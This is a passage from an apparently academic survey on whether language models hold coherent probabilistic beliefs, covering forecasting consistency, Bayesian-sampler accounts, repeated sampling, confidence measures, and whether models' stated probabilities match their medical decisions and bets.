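Potash's models answered each question without seeing their other answers. Filbry and colleagues compared this arrangement with asking linked questions in a single chat. They wrote 30 sets of forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules. The rules were that the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, that a narrower event should not be more probable than a wider one, and that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

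When linked questions were asked in separate chats, the answers broke the rule in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It put the chance of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan at 35% and the chance of no blockade at 88%. When the questions were asked in a single chat, Gemini's answers broke the rules in 10% of the sets, and Gemma-4-31B's in one of the 30.

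The rate for separate chats overstates the underlying incoherence. Filbry and colleagues counted any departure from the probability rules as a failure, however small, and asked each question only once at a temperature of 0.7, so answers that varied around coherent averages would often have failed. A few of the questions are also not quite equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, and if Elon Musk resigned from Tesla, he would be neither "removed" as chief executive nor still in the job.

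The improvement in a single chat looks like the effect of shared mental samples. A person who answered every question about Linda from the same mental sample of ten women would pass all three of these tests, even with the sampler's generic prior. The reports for an event and its negation would be (*S*+β)/(*N*+2β) and (*N*−*S*+β)/(*N*+2β), which always sum to 1. A narrower event cannot have more hits than a wider one that includes it, and redescribing an event does not change its count.

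However, the single chat preserved only the earlier questions and the model's numerical answers, not any cases those answers were based on. If the chat shows that the model gave 35% for a blockade, the model can subtract to get 65% for no blockade. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate chats lack a persistent common representation, and that models can apply the elementary rules when their earlier judgments are in the same chat. A single chat can therefore make answers coherent without revealing anything about the probabilities behind the first answer.

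GPT-5's near-perfect sums in the election study fit this explanation. Imannezhad and colleagues asked the six questions about single outcomes first, and GPT-5 could see seven of its earlier answers at a time. When it judged Biden's chance in Ohio, it could therefore still see any answer it had already given about Trump's chance there. It could no longer see those first answers when it judged most of the conjunctions, which may be why it rated some conjunctions as more probable than one of their parts. The probabilities of the four exclusive combinations for each pair of states still summed almost exactly to 1, so the later answers were more consistent with one another than with the earlier ones.

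The shared-samples and visible-answers explanations predict different totals for three mutually exclusive outcomes. With shared samples and the generic prior, separate judgments of the three sum to (*N*+3β)/(*N*+2β), which is always above 1. If the model instead adjusts its answers to those in view, they would sum to 1. An experimenter could also change the 35% in the chat to 20%. If the model then gave an 80% chance of no blockade, it would be following the visible number, since samples drawn for the first question would still support 65%.

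### A statement, its negation and its alternatives

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested sums of two and of three probabilities. Each of their 160 items has exactly one correct label out of three. For instance, a premise may support a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. In separate questions, they asked whether each label was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other two was correct. For a Bayesian sampler, the answers about a label and its negation should sum to 1 on average, and the answers about the three labels should sum to 1 + *d*.

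Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its variation between repeats would produce. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of the token "yes", and the model leaned towards "no" for both the statement and its negation. When the same model wrote out its probabilities, the sum was off by 0.122 and the model leaned towards "yes". Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the method of reading the model rather than from its underlying judgment.

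Jev's answers about the three labels summed to 1.14. Under the sampler's formulas, this gives a *d* of about 0.14, which determines the average answer for the other questions. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it follows from their averages.

| Question | Coherent average | Sampler with *d* = 0.141 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, "yes" token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
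| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.435 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.498 |

The first row matches for Jev by construction. The sampler has a real success in the second row but fails in the third. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, so a pull towards 0.5 should lower both averages equally. Qwen's averages do not fit the sampler, because a pull towards 0.5 could not lower an average of one third to 0.238.

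Jev's individual answers also fit the sampler poorly. With *d* at 0.14, a sampler would never answer below 0.14 or above 0.86, but some of Jev's answers were as extreme as 0.01 and 0.99. The same objection arose when Powell fitted the sampler to people. With β at 1, this value of *d* implies about five mental samples per answer. For a label with an underlying probability of one third, the answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, but Jev's two answers to the same question differed by only 0.012 on average.

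Jev was no more coherent when Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item in one request. The probabilities it gave for a statement and its negation again missed summing to 1 by an average of 0.064. This may be because Jev, unlike a model in a chat, does not read its answer to one question before answering the next.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule also links questions, because it says how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, measured whether models follow it. For two competing classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence *x*, the rule requires these two quantities to be equal:

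$$\text{expected}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

$$\text{observed}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

They read all the probabilities from the model's next-token distributions, using a separate instance for each. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across 6,460 combinations of classes, evidence and preceding conversation.

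The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Across five families, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so a model that made every update half the correct size would still score 1. All the models updated too little. If the evidence is four times as probable under one class as under the other, even odds should become four to one, but the Qwen model's typical response would have moved them to about two to one.

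Imran and colleagues suggest that updates fell short because the evidence consisted of phrases that were much less probable as text than the names of the classes. This explanation does not involve a pull towards 0.5, and it fits their finding that updates fell further short when the phrases were less probable. They also note that token probabilities may not reflect the beliefs that guide a model's actions. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason before answering, so the trend with size may not hold for current systems.

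### Where models calculate

Models that reason before answering can update much more accurately when a question provides the necessary numbers. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, told models how a measurement was distributed in each family, and asked for the probability of each family given a result. In one example, Gemma-4-31B gave the most likely family a probability of 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967, exactly the right answer, with reasoning. In its reasoning, it wrote out the formula for each family, filled in the numbers, and divided by the total.

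A sampling account does not describe this procedure, because the model is not estimating a proportion from a few remembered or imagined cases. There is therefore no *N* to infer from its errors. Potash's models likewise had average residuals of 0.055 or less on the simpler items that stated every probability. Some models still made errors on the longer chains of claims, where the average residual was 0.38 for Haiku, compared with 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

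When models calculate, their errors can come from using the wrong formula. In one of Potash's items, technicians had charged batteries from two production lines either slowly or quickly, and the question was what share would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had actually charged slowly. Those batteries came mostly from the better line. The correct answer is 0.605, and DeepSeek gave the right value for every probability needed to calculate it. Averaging more samples would not correct this kind of mistake.

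Sampling accounts could still explain how models answer questions that supply no numbers, such as forecasts, or that describe evidence only in words. But even then, a model may turn the words into numbers and calculate with them. On items that described equipment faults with words such as "usually", six of Potash's seven models had average residuals of only 0.04 to 0.11.

In a harder version of the protein task, no simple formula gives the answer. Google's summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described drawing random samples and averaging the results, although the model could not run such a simulation. The model gave one protein a probability of 0.847, while the reference value was 0.261. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein and got 0.266. The program used no generic prior, but one would have made almost no difference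 with a million samples.

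## Repeated questions: what resampling a model can and cannot recover

Asking a model linked questions shows whether its answers are consistent with each other. Repeating one question can help show whether a stable number underlies answers that vary. Researchers resample language models in three ways, each of which estimates a different quantity.

| Procedure | Example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
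| Counting | Ask "Will the plant close?" 100 times and count the "yes" answers | How often the model gives each answer |
| Averaging | Ask for the probability of closure 100 times and take the mean | The mean report |
| Chaining | Show the model its last answer, or data generated from it, before asking again | The distribution that the answers settle into, if they settle |

None of these quantities is by definition a credence. Suppose a Bayesian sampler has an underlying probability of 0.70 that the plant will close, and draws eleven mental samples for each answer. If it answers a yes/no question by going with the majority of its samples, as in the sampling explanation of the button task, it will say "yes" 92% of the time, so counting its answers overstates its confidence. If it gives a number instead, with β at 1, its reports will average 0.67, which understates its confidence.

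### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging a Bayesian sampler's reports reduces their scatter but doesn't remove the prior's pull toward 0.5. If the sampler answers the same question *k* times with fresh mental samples, the variance of the average is 1/*k* of the variance of a single report. In the running example, the underlying probability is 0.10 and the mean report is 0.167. A single report typically misses 0.10 by about 0.103, while the average of 100 reports typically misses it by 0.067, and further repeats reduce the error almost no further.

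To remove the rest of the error, a researcher has to run the formula for the mean report backwards. If *M* is that mean and *d* is β/(*N*+2β), as before, then

$$\theta=\frac{(N+2\beta)M-\beta}{N}=\frac{M-d}{1-2d}$$

With ten mental samples and β at 1, a mean of 0.167 gives (12 × 0.167 − 1)/10, or 0.10.

The mean does not determine *N* or β. A mean of 0.167 could come from a θ of 0.167 with no prior, from a θ of 0 with four mental samples and a β of 1, or from any θ in between.

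A researcher who repeats several questions can get the missing information from the spread of the answers. Suppose the answers to one question have a mean of 0.167 and a variance of 0.00625, and the answers to another have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01736. In the plot of variance against *M*(1−*M*) that Sundh and colleagues used, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.1, so *N* is 10. Its intercept on the vertical axis is −0.0076, so *d* is about 0.083 and β is 1.

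A researcher could also estimate *d* from a probability identity with more positive terms than negative ones, but only by assuming that the underlying probabilities are coherent. An estimate from the spread does not need that assumption, so the researcher can then test whether the probabilities are coherent. In the Linda example, the mean reports for "feminist bank teller" and "feminist and not a bank teller" are 0.150 and 0.683, which add up to 0.833, but the mean report for "feminist" is 0.750. Inverting the three means gives 0.08, 0.72 and 0.80, and the first two add up to exactly the third.

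This correction might therefore remove persistent incoherence from a model's answers. Potash found incoherence after averaging out rewording noise, but did not correct the answers in this way, so the correction could remove some of that incoherence. However, the formula returns a number whatever process produced the answers. It recovers an underlying probability only if the model works like a Bayesian sampler, and compound questions may need their own *N*.

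### Feeding answers back: the martingale test

Chaining can test coherence without assuming any particular sampler. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question over and over in one conversation, with its earlier answers in view. Write $p_n$ for the probability that it gives to option A after *n* answers. The martingale condition is

$$E[p_{n+k}\mid\text{the first }n\text{ answers}]=p_n$$

for every later step *k*. The idea is that a model learns nothing about the world by reading its own guesses, so it should not be possible to predict which way its probabilities will move. If $p_0$ is 0.70, an answer of A might raise the probability to 0.73 and any other answer might lower it to 0.63. These average to 0.70, because 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.70. If every answer raised the probability to 0.75, the model would violate the condition.

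Falck and colleagues had found violations in artificial tasks such as predicting coin tosses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted the model to assign a probability to each option and then write 100 letters, one per line, each drawn independently from those probabilities. They call this prompted predictive resampling. Because each question has only a few options, they could read each option's exact probability from the next-token distribution at every line.

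When Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about everyday knowledge in this way, its average probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers removed most of the drift by starting the list with five "seed" answers, which they got by asking the same model the question in the usual way. The seeds also greatly affected how often the model's favoured option was correct.

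| Questions | Asked directly | Repeated, no seeds | Repeated, one seed | Repeated, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 78.0% | 50.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 80.5% | 62.6% | 77.8% | 80.7% |
| Mixed subjects (TinyMMLU) | 61.2% | 46.0% | 59.2% | 61.2% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent true belief that it cannot access at the start, and that the settled probabilities reveal it. This is hard to accept because, without seeds, the probabilities settle on much worse answers than the model gives when asked directly. Kim and colleagues also argue that seeding leaves the average belief unchanged, but seeding raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, which it could not do if the average belief stayed the same. A simpler reading is that the long prompt disturbs the model's answers and the seeds restore them.

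Levelling off is also necessary but not sufficient for a martingale, as the researchers point out, and even a perfect martingale would not show that a model has beliefs. A lottery that picks A 70% of the time passes the test, and so does a system that copies its own earlier outputs. For example, suppose an urn holds seven balls marked A and three marked B, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same letter. The share of A balls may end up almost anywhere, but its expected value is always 0.70. A model that repeated letters in proportion to how often they had already appeared would behave the same way.

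Coherence of this kind also doesn't guarantee calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. On the everyday questions, the average calibration error was 0.107 with direct questioning, 0.127 without seeds, and 0.197 with five seeds. Kim and colleagues reduced the error to 0.067 by training the model to make its early predictions match its later ones and then adding five seeds. This training changes the model, so the result is not evidence of what the original model believed.

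### Chains that look for a prior

Other researchers use a method from psychology to find the prior that a model brings to a question. They run chains of prompts in which each answer helps set the next question. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new current age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again in a new prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1.

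If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, this procedure is a standard statistical algorithm called Gibbs sampling, and the distribution of answers eventually matches the model's prior. For lifespans, film takings and baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched those that people had given in similar chains. The method also produced answers to questions that GPT-4 tended to avoid when asked directly. For example, its median year for a Mars colony was 2050.

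In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The researchers simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate and repeated the process. The predicted rates moved toward 0 and 1, which suggests a prior under which most coins are heavily biased. That prior has the same U shape as the Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution that fitted everyday probability words.

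However, *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that the same pattern can appear without any prior. For example, a model that always predicts the rate it has just seen would turn three heads in ten into a prediction of 30 in 100. Eventually, ten simulated flips will come up all heads or all tails. The model will then predict 100 or 0, and the chain can never leave that value. If the chains start at 30% heads, 30% of them will end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

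Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting point, which should make no difference in the long run if a model samples from a posterior. They also used a temperature of 1.

| Model | Where the coin-flip chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | At the extremes, in proportions set by the starting point |
| GPT-4o | Almost always at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around 50% heads from every starting point |
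| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly at low rates of heads from every starting point |

For life expectancy, the starting point made little difference for any of the models. So the same model can answer almost deterministically on one task but not on another, even at the same temperature.

A chain can pass this test and still give the wrong prior. A Bayesian sampler reports the mean of its posterior rather than a random draw from it. If a model with a uniform prior did this each time it was shown ten flips, its chains would reach the same distribution from any starting point. But that distribution would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the prior, so the prior would look more concentrated than it is. GPT-4 may do this, because Zhu and Griffiths treated its answers as posterior means when they checked the priors they had found for causes and effects. For causes that produce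 an effect, those priors predicted GPT-4's other judgments barely better than a uniform prior did, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.85.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) use the log-probabilities of a fixed set of answers instead of chains. They treat these log-probabilities as the sum of a prior shared across prompts, the evidence in each prompt, and noise. In one test, they gave small open models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, so a consistent preference had to come from the model, and each model had its own strong preferences. Cheng and colleagues describe the prior as a summary of such preferences, not something the model stores.

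### Coin flips at a stated rate

Counting how often a model gives an answer reveals its credence in that answer only if the frequency and the credence roughly match. Coin-flip studies test a simpler version of this requirement by stating the rate of heads in the prompt and checking how often the model says "heads".

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read the probability of "heads" from several small open models, using 50 wordings of the prompt. All the models favoured heads. When a prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models trained only to predict text still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated rate. Models trained to follow instructions came closer to the stated rate, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

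Examples worked better than statements. Three earlier flips in the prompt improved the match considerably, although even 100 did not make it perfect. As flips accumulated, the models' probabilities moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that older flips counted for less. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from poor starting points rather than poor updating.

The same weakness appears with more than two outcomes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. When the model gave one sample per call, this share was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning, brought it no lower than 0.43. When the model described the distribution in a single call, as a list of examples or a set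 of probabilities, the share was 0.03. *Flipping Against All Odds* proposes a partial remedy based on rejection sampling, in which the model judges whether to accept samples drawn from another distribution.

These results show that a researcher cannot assume that what a model does when sampled will match what it can state. But simulating a coin is different from being unsure of a fact, and a model that simulates coins poorly might still have sensible credences about films. A model that was 70% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* would have no reason to name someone else 30% of the time. If it always gave the answer it considered most likely, a researcher who estimated its confidence by counting its answers would get 100%.

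### Who chooses the frequencies?

Keeling and Street have a more general objection to counting answers. If a language model has credences, they must be encoded in its weights, the numbers set during training. But the frequencies of its answers also depend on settings that the user chooses, so the same weights can produce very different frequencies.

Temperature is one such setting, as the earlier two-token example showed, and the sampling method is another. Top-*p* sampling keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. In the two-token example, the more probable token has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, so if *p* is 0.7, the program keeps only that token and picks it every time. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, so when *k* is 1 the program also picks the more probable token every time. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the example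 of a model whose coin probabilities are nearly right but which, sampled in this way, answers "Heads" to every prompt.

Averaged numbers have a related problem. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives its number as a single token and its answers form a bell curve, halving the temperature halves their variance. A researcher fitting the Bayesian sampler would then conclude that the model draws twice as many mental samples. The estimate of *d* would hardly change, because it depends on the ratio of the intercept to the slope, and both would halve. The inversion might therefore survive a moderate change of temperature, but the researcher could not treat *N* as a fact about the model.

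Keeling and Street partly answer their own objection by pointing out that one setting, a temperature of 1 with no truncation (top-*p* sampling with *p* at 1), is not arbitrary. Developers typically use that temperature in training, and without truncation the model gives each answer with the probability it has learned.

This removes the distortion but does not explain why the frequencies should match credences. Keeling and Street find it plausible that a person with a certain credence is disposed to report numbers close to it. For language models, they say, nobody has identified a mechanism that would reliably make the distribution of answers reflect credences. At a temperature of 1, a model trained only on text gives an answer with roughly the probability it predicts for that text. If people often repeat a misconception, the model may repeat it too, whether or not anything inside the network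 represents it as false. Sampling accounts would supply a mechanism if each answer were a draw from the underlying probabilities, but that is the claim in dispute.

Reading token probabilities directly avoids the random draw, but not the need for a link between text and belief. Keeling and Street consider several rules for making that link:

1. Use the probability of "Yes". This ignores "yes", "sure" and other tokens that mean the same.
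2. Add up the probabilities of all such tokens. Some probability still goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for "yes" and "no" will not sum to 1.
3. Divide the "yes" total by the combined total for "yes" and "no". This leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim.

There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Even if there were, rewording the question would change that number.

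### Stated, token-based and sampled confidence compared

The way researchers measure a model's confidence affects how it appears to respond to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured the stated, token-based and sampled confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o while giving them different kinds of evidence. Good evidence raised confidence on all three measures. On science questions, for example, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Evidence that gave the right answer but was based on a guess or a vague memory slightly raised token-based and sampled confidence, but had no significant effect on stated confidence. When the evidence pointed to a wrong answer, only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly. Since responding to evidence is part of what makes something a credence, a model could seem to meet that condition on one measure and fail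 it on another.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared sampled and token-based confidence on a newer model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They measured sampled confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed in meaning. They measured token-based confidence by asking the model whether an answer was true and dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

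| Measure | Stated | Token-based | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average miss when confidence in different answers should sum to 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average miss when a two-step question should equal the product of its steps | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

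Sampled confidence was by far the best guide to whether the model was right. Its perfect score in the third row is uninformative, because shares of a total always sum to 1. Stated confidence did well on two-step questions, but this is equally uninformative, because the model was nearly certain of almost everything and 1 × 1 = 1. That near-certainty also explains the large error for stated confidence in the third row, since a model that is sure of each of six different answers has a total confidence of 6 instead of 1.

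Matta and colleagues also state the assumption behind sampled confidence, which most researchers leave implicit. Under this assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness, the frequency with which a model gives an answer equals its credence in that answer. If sampled confidence breaks the rules of probability, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the frequencies don't reflect its beliefs. They add that either fault makes the numbers unsuitable for uses that require coherent probabilities. But only incoherent beliefs would count against the claim that language models have credences.

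Matta and colleagues propose a test for whether incoherent estimates reflect incoherent beliefs. An estimate that faithfully reflects beliefs should not change with the wording of the question, so if it stays the same and is still incoherent, the beliefs are probably at fault. Sampled confidence fails this test, differing by 0.163 on average between two wordings of the same question. Some of that difference may be chance, since two sets of 16 answers with the same underlying rate of 70% would differ by about 0.13 on average. Matta and colleagues reply that in six models, sensitivity to wording grew when they increased the number of answers from 4 to 16, whereas chance variation should have shrunk. If that is right, wording does affect the frequencies, and by their test the incoherence cannot be attributed to the model's beliefs.

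The frequencies also depend on the sampling temperature and on further training. Matta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Keeling and Street suggest 1. In a smaller test, they compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further on human preferences. The score for how well sampled confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than chance. So even at a temperature of 1, the frequencies partly reflect which answers people preferred during training.

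Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with the second step alone, with the director named in the prompt. They reason that the second question is strictly easier, so confidence should never be lower on it than on the first. Sampled confidence was lower on the second question in 31% of cases. This is the study's most striking sign of incoherence, but it may have another explanation.

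But suppose the model is 90% sure that the director was someone whose birthplace it knows, and the prompt then names a different director about whom it knows nothing. Its confidence about the director's birthplace should fall, and its credences could be coherent even though it was wrong about the director. It would be fairer to ask the model who directed the film and keep only the cases where it already favours the right person.

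## Choices and internal states: whether a model's stated probabilities guide anything

If someone says they are 99% sure the gas is off but goes home every day to check, we may doubt that they mean it. People usually expect a credence to guide action, and some theories define credences by the choices they explain. A language model's stated probability might not guide its decisions, because the model writes the number in one reply and makes its decision in another, and it may use different information for each. Researchers therefore compare models' stated probabilities with their decisions. They also search the network's internal states for something that works like a belief.

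### Medical decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* counts a number as a model's subjective probability only if it helps explain the model's choices. The paper assumes a decision maker who pursues some goal but chooses with a little randomness. The chances of taking each action, $\lambda_a$, are those that maximise

$$\sum_a\lambda_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)-C(\lambda)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the subjective probability of outcome *s*, $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action *a* if *s* occurs, and *C* allows for randomness. Researchers can test a model without knowing *u* or *C*, because two requirements hold for any *u* and *C*. First, the probability must reflect everything the decision maker knows about the outcome. For example, among patients with the same stated probability of heart disease, the model's diagnoses should not help distinguish the ill from the healthy. Second, choices must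 move with the probability, so that a higher probability of illness favours actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In separate prompts, each model gave the probability of the condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

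All 16 combinations of model and task failed the requirement that the stated probability include all the information about the patient's condition that affects the model's choice. Adding the patient's true condition to the stated probability improved predictions of the model's action by between 0% and 23%, depending on the combination. In 12 combinations, some improvement remained after the researchers controlled for the patient's other details. Choices still mostly moved with the stated probabilities. When a model chose between "yes" and "no", only Llama on the diabetes task showed significant reversals of this pattern, although reversals were more common when deferring was an option.

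However, a Bayesian sampler would also fail the first requirement. Suppose its underlying probability of illness, θ, is 0.3 for half of all patients and 0.7 for the other half, and that these match the true rates of illness. The sampler draws ten mental samples to report a probability and ten fresh ones to make a diagnosis. It diagnoses illness when most of the fresh samples are cases of illness, and guesses when they tie. Patients with a reported probability of exactly 0.5 are an even mix of the two groups. Among them, 66% of those it diagnoses as ill will be ill, compared with 34% of the rest. The diagnosis therefore adds information beyond the report, even though both depend on the same θ.

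Scatter of this kind may explain part of the result, since a model's repeated probabilities for the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.10. A researcher could test this by averaging many reports for each patient. If the model is a Bayesian sampler, its average report depends only on θ, so the diagnosis would then add nothing.

The paper also checked the models' probabilities against the law of total probability. Models whose decisions fitted their probabilities well were not consistently more coherent, so a model's stated probabilities can guide its choices fairly well and still break the rules of probability.

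### Bets against a stated view

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found that models' choices matched their probabilities much less closely. They first tested belief updating by giving seven models part of a patient's record and reading the probability of diabetes from the next-token distribution. They then revealed the rest of the record and read the probability again. They also asked how probable the new evidence was with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. This "correct" probability follows from the model's other answers, so it may be medically wrong.

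The gap between the two averaged up to 30%. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information by then. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three open models tested, followed Bayes' rule most closely, whereas Imran and colleagues had found that larger models follow it more closely.

A sampler's prior would not produce gaps this large. If the first probability of diabetes is 0.30, and the new evidence has a probability of 0.80 with diabetes and 0.20 without it, the second probability should be 0.63. With ten mental samples and β at 1, a Bayesian sampler asked directly for the second probability answers 0.61 on average, and its average answers to the other questions imply 0.60.

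For the betting test, Pal and colleagues used open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's probability, then told it the market's probability and asked it to bet to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its wealth. Under the logarithmic goal, a model with a credence of *p* should stake (*p*−*q*)/(1−*q*) of its money on "yes" when the price *q* is lower than *p*. With a credence of 0.60 and a price of 0.50, it should stake a fifth.

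No model chose the side favoured by its own probability in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models chose the other side in more than half of theirs. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so a failure to understand betting does not fully explain the results.

The models were shown the market price only when they bet, and they may have treated it as evidence. If a model moved only part of the way towards the price, this would not explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that started at 60% and was shown a price of 20% might drop to 30%, but "yes" would still be underpriced. A model that moved all the way to the price would have no reason to prefer either side. The prompt may have encouraged models to do this by describing the market as fair.

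The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama scored 0.64 on one set of factual questions when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, and −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models chose roughly as someone with their stated probabilities would, although all the models were overconfident. Each model faced a series of nine coding jobs that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. For each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

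This test was easier to pass than the betting one in two ways. The models gave probabilities and decisions in the same conversation, so they could act on numbers they had just written. Barkan and colleagues also inferred each model's attitude to risk from its decisions. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer jobs, while its stated chance of success fell only a little. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion, but the failures may instead have changed its decisions without much changing its stated probability.

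Smolin and Wilder avoided both difficulties by putting the same decision to a model in several separate prompts. For example, they told it to act if the probability exceeded one third, offered it a bet that won two points or lost one, or said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three versions call for acting when the probability is above one third. Weaker models' thresholds varied between versions and were often higher for bets. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed threshold in all of them. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other replies over 90% as well as a number inferred from all the remaining replies. The models that Pal and colleagues tested are older, so their bets may reflect a weakness that the strongest models have largely lost.

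### Chance and steady mismatches

On a sampling account, a single mismatch between a report and a choice means little. Suppose a model's underlying probability for an event is 0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents. If the model draws eleven mental samples to report a probability and eleven fresh ones to place a bet, the report and the bet will favour opposite sides 37% of the time. At 0.70 this falls to 14%, and at 0.90 it almost never happens. Chance mismatches should therefore occur mostly on questions where the underlying probability is close to the ticket price.

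A model might draw one set of samples to state a probability and an independent set to choose a bet. If *r* is the chance that a set favours "yes", the two sets disagree with probability 2*r*(1−*r*), which is at most one half. Fresh samples therefore cannot fully explain why GPT models bet against their own probabilities most of the time.

If only chance separates a model's reported probabilities from its bets, two bets on the same question should disagree as often as a bet and a report do. Pal and colleagues found that the directions of each model's bets under the two goals were 85–90% correlated. The two bets therefore went opposite ways at most about 15% of the time, whereas bets and reported probabilities disagreed at least 21% of the time. These figures are close enough that chance could explain much of the mismatch for the model with the best match, but most of the mismatch for the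 GPT models must be systematic.

A steady mismatch needs another explanation. A sampling account could attribute it to the prior, if a model uses the prior in its reports but not in its bets. Suppose θ is 0.10, the price is 13 cents, and the model draws ten samples for each answer. With β at 1, 65% of its reports will exceed 0.13, but if it bets by the share of hits alone, it will bet against the event 74% of the time. However, this explanation works only when the price falls between θ and the mean report, so it cannot explain steady mismatches across many different questions.

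The wording of a bet might also lead the model to recall different cases than a direct question would, much as people recall more words when cued with "ing" than with "n" as the sixth letter. The report and the bet would then be based on different underlying probabilities. Or the model may have learned separately how people state probabilities and how they bet, without any credence underlying both. Repeating the questions would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same mismatch every time.

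Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, without asking for a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both came after the same reasoning. We would expect this if the reasoning contained the mental samples, but any text that argued for one conclusion would also push the probability and the decision the same way. In either case, comparing a stated probability with a decision from a separate run understates the connection between them.

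### Tests based on choices alone

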